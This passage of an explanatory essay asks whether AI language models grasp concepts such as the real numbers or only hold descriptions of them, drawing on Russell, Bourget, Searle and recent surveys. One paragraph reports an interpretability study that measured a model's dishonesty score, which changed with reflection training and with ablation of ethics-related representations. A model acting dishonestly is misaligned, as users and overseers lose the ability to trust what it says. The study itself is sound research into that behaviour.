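# Whether AI systems understand concepts or only hold descriptions of them

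## The question, and the distinction between acquaintance and description

The real numbers are the numbers that mark positions on a continuous line. They include the whole numbers, the fractions, and numbers such as π and the square root of two, which no fraction equals. When a person who knows some mathematics thinks about the real numbers, she seems to have the numbers themselves in mind, and not just words for them. AI systems now produce correct sentences about the real numbers too, but many people suspect that these systems have only the words, or at best a definition. Whether people and AI systems really differ in this way is a question in the philosophy of mind and language. It also matters in practice, because people who give instructions to a machine want it to interpret them as intended.

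A concept here is whatever a thinker uses to think of a thing or a kind of thing, as opposed to the word for it. The concept of the real numbers is a good test case because nobody has ever seen or touched a real number. With the taste of coffee, discussion tends to stop at the easy answer that the person has tasted it and the machine has not. There is no such easy answer for the real numbers. Mathematicians have also defined them exactly, so we can check what a given definition settles and what it leaves open.

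There seem to be three ways a thinker might have the real numbers in mind. She might grasp them directly, so that having the concept does not consist in holding any description or guess, much as someone in pain can think of the pain without first finding a phrase that fits it. She might hold a description, a condition meant to pick the numbers out, such as "the complete ordered field". Or she might hold a hypothesis about what other people mean. Suppose a student hears the phrase "real number" in a lecture and wonders whether it covers only the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. She gives that account some probability, then drops it for a better one when the lecturer calls π a real number and adds that π solves no such equation. Hypotheses of this kind usually contain descriptions, since the student must frame each candidate somehow, but they also involve uncertainty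 and refer to other people's usage.

### What the real numbers are

The rational numbers are the fractions p/q, where p and q are whole numbers and q is not zero. They do not fill the number line, even though there is another rational number between any two of them. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has a length whose square is 2, and no fraction has that square. If (p/q)² = 2 with p/q in lowest terms, then p² = 2q², so p is even and we can write p = 2k. Then q² = 2k², so q is also even, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

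The gap lies between the positive fractions whose square is less than 2 and those whose square is more than 2. Many fractions, such as 3/2 and 2, are larger than everything in the first group, but there is no smallest one among them. For any positive fraction r, the fraction s = (2r + 2)/(r + 2) is on the same side of the gap as r and closer to it. If r² is less than 2, then s is larger than r and s² is still less than 2. If r² is more than 2, then s is smaller than r and s² is still more than 2. Starting from 1, the rule gives 4/3, 7/5, 24/17 and so on, without ever reaching a fraction whose square is 2.

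Nineteenth-century mathematicians closed the gaps in two main ways. Richard Dedekind used cuts. A cut divides all the fractions into two non-empty classes, a lower and an upper, such that every member of the lower class is less than every member of the upper class and the lower class has no greatest member. In the usual version of his method, a real number is a cut, and the square root of two is the cut whose upper class contains exactly the positive fractions with a square greater than 2. The other method uses Cauchy sequences, named after Augustin-Louis Cauchy. A sequence of fractions is a Cauchy sequence if, for any positive fraction, however small, there is a place in the sequence after which any two terms differ by less than that fraction. One example is 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, which follows the decimals of the square root of two. Many sequences close in on the same point, so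 two sequences count as the same real number when the difference between their corresponding terms shrinks to zero.

One construction defines a real number as a cut, which is a pair of classes of fractions, and the other defines it as a class of sequences, so the two give different objects. Mathematicians seldom mind, because both constructions satisfy the axioms of a complete ordered field. "Field" means that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual laws of arithmetic. "Ordered" means that one of any two different numbers is smaller, that adding the same number to both preserves their order, and that the product of two positive numbers is positive. "Complete" means that every non-empty collection of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The fractions satisfy every axiom except completeness. For example, the collection of fractions below the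 square root of two has upper bounds among the fractions, but no least one. Given a strong enough logic, any two structures that satisfy all the axioms have the same form, though philosophers dispute how much this achieves.

This raises some doubt about whether people have "the numbers themselves" in mind. If a person is directly aware of the numbers, we should be able to ask her whether they are cuts or classes of sequences, but hardly anyone has an answer. A defender of direct grasp can reply that she grasps the structure that the two constructions share. That may be right, but she would then need to explain how anyone becomes directly aware of a structure with infinitely many places.

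### Russell's distinction

Most of this debate still relies on the British philosopher Bertrand Russell's distinction between acquaintance and description. Russell (1905), in *On denoting*, gave the example of the solar system's centre of mass. Astronomers know that it is a definite point at any instant, and they can state a number of truths about it, but nobody has the point presented to them. They know it only as the thing a certain phrase describes. Russell gave the full account in *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1910–11), which defined acquaintance as a direct cognitive relation in which a person is aware of the object itself. In a 1912 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, he added that acquaintance does not come through inference or through "any knowledge of truths".

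Russell's first examples are sense-data, such as the colour that someone sees or the noise that she hears. He adds some of her own mental states, such as a desire for food that she notices. He also includes universals, which are properties and relations that many things can share. Someone who has seen enough yellow things, and is intelligent enough, becomes aware of yellow as such. (Russell uses "concept" for a universal that someone is aware of, which is narrower than the use above.) People can tell that when A comes before B and B comes before C, A must also come before C, whatever A, B and C are. He thinks it is hard to see how they could know this, since it concerns no things in particular, unless they were acquainted with the relation "before" itself. The argument applies almost unchanged to "less than", the relation that orders the real numbers.

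Russell's list of things we know by acquaintance excludes physical objects and other people's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a test by doubt, under which you are not acquainted with an object if you could be in the same state while it did not exist. A vivid dream of a table might be just like seeing one, so the table fails the test. On Russell's account, people also know tables by description. His distinction therefore does not support the claim that people are acquainted with physical objects while machines have only descriptions of them.

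To know an object by description is to know that exactly one thing has a certain property. Russell's examples are ordered by increasing distance from acquaintance. Bismarck, if people are acquainted with themselves at all, could use his own name to refer directly to himself. A friend of his was acquainted only with certain sights and sounds, and knew Bismarck as the body and mind connected with them. Later generations think of him as, for example, the first Chancellor of the German Empire. The man in the iron mask is more distant still, because people know that he existed but not who he was. The longest-lived of men is the most distant, because people can judge nothing about him beyond what the description contains.

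Russell leaves it unclear whether someone who knows a thing by description knows the thing itself or only some truths. On his analysis, "the F is G" means that there is exactly one F and that it is G, or in symbols, ∃x(∀y(Fy ↔ y = x) ∧ Gx). No part of this formula stands for the particular object that happens to be F. Bar-Elli (1989), in *Acquaintance, knowledge and description in Russell*, points out that knowing such a proposition therefore involves no cognitive relation to the object, although Russell keeps presenting knowledge by description as a way of knowing objects. Wahl, in *Knowledge by description*, likewise finds it unclear whether Russell believed that there really was such knowledge. If holding the description "the complete ordered field" amounts only to knowing that exactly one structure meets a condition, then a person or a machine could hold it without thinking about the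 real numbers in any fuller sense. Bar-Elli reverses the order of explanation, arguing that we cannot make sense of acquaintance as a way of knowing objects unless the subject already has the general idea of knowing objects by description.

### The principle of acquaintance, and learning from text

Russell held the principle that every proposition a person can understand consists "wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted". So someone who understands the sentence about the first Chancellor need not be acquainted with Bismarck, but she must be acquainted with whatever her description is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* gives the example of the tallest living man. One can believe that he exists without any idea who he is, so long as one grasps what it is to be tallest, to be alive and to be a man. Russell defends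 the principle by saying it is scarcely credible that someone could make a judgment without knowing what the judgment is about, and he thinks the principle is evident to anyone who understands it. But one can grant that a thinker must in some sense know what she is thinking about and still deny that only direct awareness gives her that knowledge. Perhaps her ability to use the concept correctly or her ties to other speakers are enough.

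Russell's principle restricts learning from text less than one might expect. Nearly everyone who knows anything about Bismarck learned it from books or conversation. Russell allows for this, since the judgment rests on "a testimony heard or read" and the reader is acquainted with the marks on the page. He even allows a description as thin as "the man whose name was *Julius Cæsar*". A beginner could likewise start from "the numbers that people call real" and improve on it. But Russell does rule out a learner for whom every word leads only to further words. The chain must end somewhere in things of which the learner is directly aware, such as colours, sounds or relations.

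If an AI system is aware of nothing, it is acquainted with nothing. Russell's principle is that understanding a proposition requires acquaintance with all its constituents, so such a system understands no proposition. It therefore can't hold a description in Russell's sense either, because that requires applying concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and storing a string of words is not enough. The popular contrast between a person who has the real numbers and a machine that has a description of them uses Russell's terms, but his theory doesn't support it. Anyone who wants to say that the machine holds a description has to reject the principle or find something with which the machine is acquainted.

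People also reach some concepts through definitions rather than by direct acquaintance. In his work on the foundations of mathematics, Russell defined a real number as a class of ratios, so that the square root of two is the class of ratios that are negative, zero, or have a square less than 2. He built the ratios from the whole numbers, and the whole numbers from classes. For Russell, then, the real numbers are not simple objects of acquaintance, as a patch of yellow is. His principle of acquaintance requires only that a person be acquainted with the ingredients of the definition, which are relations and logical notions. He also held that logic, unlike history or geography, makes no reference to particular existing things. A learner who has never encountered any particular thing is therefore at less of a disadvantage with the square root of two than with Bismarck, provided that she can grasp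 the relations. The question is then whether anything can grasp relations from text alone.

A problem about acquaintance, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Gilbert Ryle, gives a further reason to doubt that awareness alone could supply the real numbers. A viewer sees all 48 speckles on the near side of a hen, yet cannot tell her experience from one of 47 or 49. One reply limits knowledge by acquaintance to features that a person recognises at once, such as having three sides, and excludes those that she has to work out, such as having 27. This may well save the theory for colours and triangles, but it does little for the square root of two, because no picture of a line, in the mind or on paper, distinguishes that number from a fraction that matches its first twenty decimal places.

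### What a language model does

Most of the AI systems in question have a language model at their core, that is, a neural network which its developers train to predict text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes the steps. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers. In each layer a mechanism that engineers call attention adjusts the list for one token in the light of other tokens in the text, so that "play" in "the children play" ends up with a different list from "play" in "theatrical play". The lists that the network computes at a given layer are its activations there. From the last layer it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one accordingly, adds it to the text and starts again.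 The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, x_T is then the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Developers train the network to predict the next word in a vast body of text, adjusting its internal settings to improve its predictions. They usually then train it further to follow instructions. Schüle thinks this further training leaves the network's core semantic capacities largely unchanged, though he notes that others disagree.

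Given the words "The square root of two is not a rational", a good model puts most of the probability on "number". The program does not look up a definition at any point in this procedure. The claim that the machine has only a definition of the real numbers is therefore an interpretation of its settings and activations, not a report of how it works. Competing interpretations include that they contain no concept of the real numbers at all and that they contain a rather good one.

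The meaning of "language model" has also widened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for large networks that process images, computer code and commands to other software as well as prose. It describes agents in which a surrounding program calls the model repeatedly and feeds back the results of its actions. An argument about a learner that has only text needs some adjustment before it applies to such a system.

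### How opinion divided, and the four views

Researchers were split on these matters before the current generation of systems. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 researchers with recent publications in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to get computers to handle human language. They were about 5% of all who qualified. The survey asked whether some model that learns only from text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed for a model that also has other data, such as images and sensor readings. The question was about what is possible in principle, and the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined. The even split may partly reflect who answered, since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed against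 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association.

Two years later, *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) asked 105 people whether language models have knowledge, which is a related but different question from whether they understand. About half of the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

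| Do language models have knowledge? | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, in practice | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Possibly, in theory | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found fault with the question. The sample had about 38 computer scientists, so the gap between 34% and 31% is about one person, but the difference between the two professions is too large to dismiss that way. Part of it seems to come from definitions. Fierro and colleagues use Llama-3-8B, a small model of the time, to show how the definition of knowledge can change the answer. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. It did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires all of a believer's other beliefs to be consistent with what she knows, but it did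 if knowledge requires only that the belief mostly lead to correct predictions on relevant matters.

Four views of what it takes to grasp a concept have shaped the debate. The first is that it takes conscious acquaintance. On this view, a thinker has a concept such as that of the real numbers only if there is something it is like for her to think with it, so a system without experience lacks the concept, however well it performs. The second is that grasp consists in correct use together with the right inner structure. On this view, a system that correctly calculates, proves and applies results about the real numbers, and does so by suitable inner means, has the concept whether or not it feels anything. The third is that speakers borrow reference from their community. A person who can't define the real numbers still refers to them because she uses the word as mathematicians do, and perhaps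 a machine that learned from mathematicians' writings does too. The fourth is that people also have only descriptions, or hypotheses, and that the sense of having the numbers themselves in mind is an illusion or at least proves nothing.

The views differ first on whether direct grasp exists, and people who believe it does disagree about whether it requires consciousness. The views also differ on whether what fixes a thought's reference lies inside the thinker. Examining a network's activations could settle the matter only if it does. On the fourth view, either some description is good enough to single out the real numbers, or people do not single them out either. Someone who accepts that people and machines both work with descriptions can still think that people hold better ones.

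## The view that grasping a concept takes conscious acquaintance

People with achromatopsia see no colours. They can still learn that ripe tomatoes are red, and can know more about the physics of red light than most painters do, yet something about redness seems to escape them. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who had the condition, wrote that none of his theoretical knowledge helped him understand what colours really are. On the view that grasping a concept takes conscious acquaintance, Nordby did not grasp the concept of red because he had never experienced red, and any thinker who lacks the experience relevant to a concept fails to grasp it in the same way.

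Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, works this view out in more detail than most. He starts from the difference between believing a proposition (what a complete thought represents) and grasping it. He thinks a person's grasp can improve while the relevant beliefs stay the same. Someone who reads that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth believes it at once, but grasps it better when she pictures a basketball beside an apple seed. A student has checked every line of a proof and has a trusted teacher's word that the conclusion follows, but sees that it follows only after many more readings. A smoker knows the risks for fifteen years but quits only when a colleague gets lung cancer. A proposition also need not be true to be grasped. A person who grasps Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two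 primes, would still grasp it if it turned out to be false.

The smoker is the least convincing example, since fear might explain why she quit. Bourget grants that an emotion can change behaviour directly, but thinks the experience more typically works by making the person grasp a fact they already believed. The examples of the colour-blind person and the student with the proof don't depend on this claim.

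### The case against the inferential theory

The main rival is what Bourget calls the inferential theory. On this theory, a thinker grasps a proposition to the extent that her thought of it is suitably connected, through inference or something like it, to her other mental states, including her intentions to act. A machine might have such connections without any conscious experience, so a defender of conscious acquaintance has to show that they are not enough for grasping a proposition.

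Bourget first asks how a thinker's grasp of a proposition depends on the inferences she can draw from it. The natural measure, the proportion of the proposition's consequences that she can draw, fails because every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many. If a thinker can draw k of them, her share of any n consequences is at most k/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so nobody would grasp anything. Counting the inferences that a perfect reasoner would draw would instead imply that everybody fully grasps whatever they can think. These are problems for a theory that counts consequences. Someone could instead hold that a few inferences are central to a concept, such as the step from "a is less than b" and "b is less than c" to "a is less than c". Bourget points out that this theory would need a criterion for which inferences matter, but he doesn't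 show that there can't be one.

Bourget also argues that inference is not enough. The volume of the Sun is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. He can infer from this that the Sun is larger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball, but he does not really grasp how big it is. He thinks nothing passing through his mind would have been different if the numeral had stood for a number ten times as large. A colour-blind expert could learn to draw more inferences about colours than people with normal colour vision can. She could even use a label, "R", for what red experiences are like, and conclude that the next fire engine will cause R in other people, without grasping what R is.

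Grasping also doesn't seem to require much inference. Someone looking at a rectangular page grasps its shape even if she can't work out that two identical triangles would make it up. Bourget adds that the inferential theory makes a good explanation circular. We want to say that a smoker stopped because she finally grasped the danger. But if grasping the danger consists in being ready to act on her belief about it, it can't explain why she became ready to act.

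Finally, he claims that in his examples, grasp improves a great deal while the ability to draw inferences hardly changes. This is plausible for colours but less so for the proof. A student who sees why the conclusion follows can usually say which step depends on which assumption and adapt the argument to a new problem. The inferential theory does best on the proof, which is also the example closest to the real numbers.

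### Grasping as experiencing

On Bourget's own theory, grasping a proposition at a given moment means having a phenomenally conscious experience with that proposition as its content. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. To grasp that some tomatoes are red, for example, a person must have an experience that presents them as red. A feeling of "now I get it" is not enough, because people can have that feeling without understanding anything. A person can grasp something while asleep because she is disposed to have the right experience when she needs it.

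If experiences were only sensory, the theory could hardly explain how someone grasps a proof. Bourget therefore holds that there is also something it is like to think, and that this experience can include some fairly abstract contents. Many people find no such experience when they introspect. He replies that noticing an experience takes memory and attention, so we should expect most experiences of thinking to go unnoticed. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone who finds no such experience might have one she hasn't noticed.

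In 2015 Bourget held that grasp at a moment is all or nothing. On that view, someone who seems to half-grasp the relative sizes of the Sun and the Earth fully grasps a different, vaguer proposition. His *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* instead lets grasp come in degrees, and extends the theory, which he now calls experientialism, from propositions to concepts. On this theory, the mental representation of some content C is "graspy" to the extent that it consists of experiences the thinker is having, or is disposed to have, of close versions of all of C's constituents. Something is a constituent of C if nobody could experience C without experiencing it too.

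Bourget's example is Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads about the volume of the Sun and then finds a scale drawing. Her experience can't contain the Sun itself or the exact ratio, but she can experience one ball being something like a million times bigger than another. She then thinks that the Sun is *that* much larger, and the drawing shows her how much "that" is. Her experience is part of her thought and doesn't merely occur alongside it. Bourget calls thoughts with no such support "empty" and accepts that people have many of them.

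Bourget has also changed his method. He now treats "grasping" as a name for whatever feature of the mind unites the clear examples, much as biologists use "fish" for a kind whose nature they had to discover. He therefore gives little weight to intuitions about remote cases. Some critics argue that a beaver that experienced a complicated proposition but couldn't reason about it at all wouldn't grasp it. Bourget compares the beaver to a person so absorbed by a revelation that she momentarily can't think of anything else. But unlike the beaver, that person could use what she has grasped a minute later. The example suggests that experience needs some connection to use before it counts as grasp.

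### Mary and the colour red

Bourget takes his central example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who introduced it in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind. The example matters here only for what Mary gains when she sees red.

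On the acquaintance reading, Mary gains no new fact. Earl Conee argued in *Phenomenal Knowledge* (1994) that she becomes acquainted with a quality of experience she previously knew only through truths about it, as someone who has read a lot about a city comes to know it by going there. Bourget's account is similar. Mary already knew that ripe tomatoes are red, and now she grasps it. In his version of the story, she could not even imagine colours before. The acquaintance reading is compatible with the view that all facts are physical, and many who hold that view say that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way.

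The main alternative is the ability hypothesis of Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis. They held that Mary gains know-how, as someone does when learning to ride a bicycle, and that she can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. If that is all she gains, her story does not support the view that grasping a concept takes conscious acquaintance with a quality, and perhaps a machine could have abilities that serve the same purpose.

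Conee replied with two cases. A person with no visual imagination still knows what red is like while she stares at a tomato, so the ability to imagine red isn't necessary. Martha is very good at imagining a shade that lies between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but has heard that it lies midway between two reds she knows. She can imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like, so the ability isn't sufficient either. A defender of the hypothesis can appeal instead to the ability to recognise a colour later. But people can tell apart shades that they can't reliably recognise from memory, and they seem to know what each shade is like while they look at it.

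For colours, then, acquaintance seems to be more than a set of abilities. But this may be because part of what we want to know about red is how it looks. That reason doesn't apply to the square root of two, which has no appearance.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle offered a more direct argument about machines in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself shut in a room with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in cards with questions in Chinese, though he doesn't know they are questions. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes these back. The rules are so good that his replies read like those of a fluent Chinese speaker. Searle is executing a program, but he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer executing the same program has nothing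 relevant that he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

Searle's argument would apply to a language model even though nobody wrote its rules by hand. After training, a person with enough paper and patience could do the network's arithmetic without understanding the language of the text.

According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and the whole, with its rule book, cards and notes, may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any character meant. But defenders of the reply can say that the memorised rules would sustain a second train of thought, one that the English speaker can't report on. His honest "I don't understand" would be evidence only about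 himself. This seems right, so the story doesn't prove Searle's conclusion, but the reply also gives no reason to think that the system does understand. For that we would need a theory of what understanding is.

The Chinese room doesn't show by itself that understanding requires consciousness. In 1980 Searle argued that programs don't understand because they lack the causal powers of brains. He made the link to consciousness in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he argued that a mental state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Anyone who uses the Chinese room to support the conscious acquaintance view needs this extra claim. Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *AI and Consciousness* that Searle limited his doubts to standard computers and left open that a machine of another design could be conscious.

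### From colours to numbers

With large numbers, people are sometimes in much the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese room. The equation 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, but in binary it is 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which even readers who know the notation have to work to check. Bourget argues that if we grasped the numbers themselves, the equation would be equally obvious in both notations. He concludes that we mostly grasp symbols and rules, which let us imitate a thinker who does grasp facts about large numbers. A schoolchild doing long multiplication, unlike the man in the room, knows what the digits are for, but on this account she does not grasp the numbers themselves.

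In a later paper, Bourget likewise thinks people probably can't fully grasp most abstract mathematical claims, though some gifted mathematicians may stretch their powers of experience with practice. A student who works with spaces of many dimensions can project a vector onto a plane and picture the result. Practice with the formulas helps her call up such pictures when she needs them, and the pictures give her a partial grasp.

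In the case of the real numbers, a person can picture a line and experience one point as lying before another, and perhaps a stretch of the line as having an edge. She can't experience infinitely many points or the completeness of the line, but she may be able to experience the logical form of the axiom that states its completeness. Bourget describes a philosophy student, Sue, who can recite a difficult claim and the definitions of its terms but can't tell whether it is true. After years of training, she takes in the structure of the whole claim at once and sees that it is true. A mathematician may have the completeness axiom in mind in this way, but she is then conscious of a description and how its parts fit together. On Bourget's theory, therefore, people grasp the real numbers only partially, and they do so partly through a description that they consciously understand. This is far from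 the popular view that people grasp the numbers themselves while machines have only a definition.

In the 1964 version of *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, an essay on how many real numbers there are, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that we have "something like a perception" of the objects of set theory. These would include the real numbers if they are defined as Dedekind cuts, which are sets. His evidence was that the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true", and he saw no reason to trust such intuition less than the senses. But he also wrote that it need not give immediate knowledge of its objects. He thought we may form our ideas of sets from something else that is immediately given, as we form ideas of physical things from sensations. That would not be acquaintance with sets by Russell's standard, which requires direct awareness.

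Relying on how compelling an axiom feels is also risky. Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic, accepted a principle which implies that for every condition, there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. This seemed obvious until Russell considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction.

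Paul Benacerraf raised a more general difficulty in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). We know about the tomato because light from it reaches our eyes. If numbers are abstract objects outside space and time, they emit no light and cause nothing. Benacerraf assumed that knowing about an object requires some causal connection with it, which would mean nobody could know anything about numbers, yet people do know that 7 is prime. Perhaps his assumption is too strong, since we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise has no effect on us today. Hartry Field later restated the problem without that assumption. He argued that mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and that if numbers have no influence on mathematicians, something else must explain this accuracy. Proof explains much of it, but proofs start from axioms, which Gödel thought we perceive.

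Elijah Chudnoff has tried to describe awareness of abstract objects in a way that meets Benacerraf's objection. Someone who imagines folding a circle may find that it seems true that a circle is symmetrical about each of its diameters, and may also seem to see what makes this true. For Chudnoff, as Bourget summarises him, an intuition is an experience with both of these features. In *Awareness of Abstract Objects* (2013), he argues that some intuitions do make us aware of abstract objects. Seeing a tomato depends causally on the tomato, but an intuition can depend on its object in another way, because the object helps to make the experience what it is.

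This may work for circles, where a mental picture supplies much of what is needed. But a picture of a line looks the same whether the line contains all the real numbers or only the fractions. Chudnoff would have to explain what else in the experience makes it depend on one of these structures and not the other.

Bourget can avoid Benacerraf's problem because his theory doesn't require the experienced thing to exist. A hallucinated drawing would have served Tara just as well. Acquaintance in Russell's sense, by contrast, requires an object that exists. Without that requirement, Bourget's theory can't guarantee that a conscious mathematician is in touch with the real numbers themselves. Two people could have rich experiences of "the number line" and it would still be unclear which structure, if any, they had in mind.

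### What the view implies for machines

On this view, we can't say whether a machine grasps the real numbers until we know whether it is conscious. Its experiences would also need the right contents. A conscious system that experienced only text would be in Nordby's position with regard to red. It might do better with numbers, since text contains order and logical structure.

A machine without experience might still be very capable. Bourget says that practised manipulation of symbols can solve problems without grasping the concepts involved. In the earlier paper, he also says that a colour-blind person who asks for a red shirt really does want a red one. So someone who fails to grasp a concept may still use it to refer. Some philosophers go further and hold that states represent things only through consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, largely set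 such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system has phenomenal properties. They argue that, according to several theories that explain representation in physical terms, language models do represent the world.

Many people find it natural to say that a good language model understands them. Bourget compares this to calling a whale a fish because it looks like one. He adds that even if a machine could reason without experience, experience could still play a role in human reasoning, just as calcium ions play a role in neurons even though a machine can work without them. The calcium point is a good one, but the whale comparison assumes that language models differ from people in the respect that matters for understanding, and whether they do depends on what consciousness is.

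Experts disagree about whether AI systems are or will soon be conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody knows whether they soon will be, and that companies will have built thousands or millions of disputable cases before anybody does. He cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that consciousness may essentially have, such as unity, a sense of oneself as a subject, and availability to reasoning and report. He argues that we can't learn which of them are essential by introspection or by analysing the concept. If he is right, listing the features a system has won't settle whether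 it is conscious.

### A workspace inside language models

The most detailed new evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from.

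They looked for something similar in the activations of language models. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and position t in a text. The researchers measured how a small change to it would alter the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging picks out words the model is generally disposed to output, rather than those it is about to output. The researchers call the part of the activations they find this way the J-space.

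The researchers had selected these representations only for being reportable, and found that the model also reasons with them. In one test, the model worked out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The J-space contained 9 and then 7, though the model wrote neither. In another, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, models that could not use the J-space still conversed normally but lost their more complex abilities.

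A training experiment also suggests that what a model is ready to say affects what it does, even when it doesn't say it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to give principled answers when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score on a separate test, where nobody asked it to reflect, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word-directions related to ethics and reflection from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

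This is good evidence for a small set of representations that a model can report, control and use flexibly. Philosophers call that access consciousness, which concerns how a system uses information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether there is anything it is like to be the model. They also acknowledge that their method mostly finds concepts with one-token names, and that the models lack parts of the brain's workspace, such as separate specialised processors and the loops that keep content active.

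*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects outside comments that Anthropic invited, along with a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on an open-weight model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, called the result a landmark. They hold that becoming conscious of something is simply its entering the workspace, and they expect the further question of what it is like to fade away as the science improves. Even so, they list large differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and it has not yet fully shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that marks conscious perception in the brain. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues,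 writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, consider this the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from studies of the insides of language models, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have any experience.

If Dehaene and Naccache are right about consciousness, the J-space is some evidence that language models at least partly meet Bourget's condition for grasp. But consciousness would then depend on how information moves through a system, so the view that grasp takes conscious acquaintance would differ little from the view that it takes the right inner structure. If consciousness requires something more, such as a living body, a language model could have a perfect workspace and still grasp no concepts.

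## The view that grasp consists in correct use and inner structure

Knowing what a prime number is doesn't seem to involve any special experience. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Someone who has the concept can work out that a prime greater than 2 must be odd, and that 91 isn't prime because it is 7 × 13. She can also see why seven pebbles can't be arranged in two or more equal rows of at least two pebbles each. According to conceptual role theory, having the concept consists in being able to do things like these. A concept's role is the pattern of inferences and uses it takes part in, and a thinker has the concept if something in her plays that role.

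The philosopher Ned Block illustrated conceptual role theory with Newton's equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. A student learns the three concepts together by using this and other equations to solve problems, and most people who use the equation well can say little about what forces or masses ultimately are. The theory allows force and mass to be explained in terms of each other, which would be circular in a dictionary, because it holds that grasping these concepts consists in knowing how to use them all together.

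Russell held that every chain of definitions had to end in acquaintance. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, agrees that people have to take the meanings of a few words as given, but thinks that for most people, including professional mathematicians, the meaning of an axiom is its role in a formal system. He offers no evidence about mathematicians, and Gödel did not see axioms this way.

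### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) applied the theory to AI in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They were replying to the objection that a model trained only on text has no meanings, because nothing connects its words to objects. They argue that many human concepts don't get their meaning from such a connection either. People understand "justice", which has no object one could point to, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't refer to anything real. Even "postage stamp" depends less on its objects than one might think. People would recognise stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or scents used as stamps by intelligent ants, though they had never considered them, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

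These examples show that people can extend a concept well beyond the objects they have met, but not that reference never matters. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

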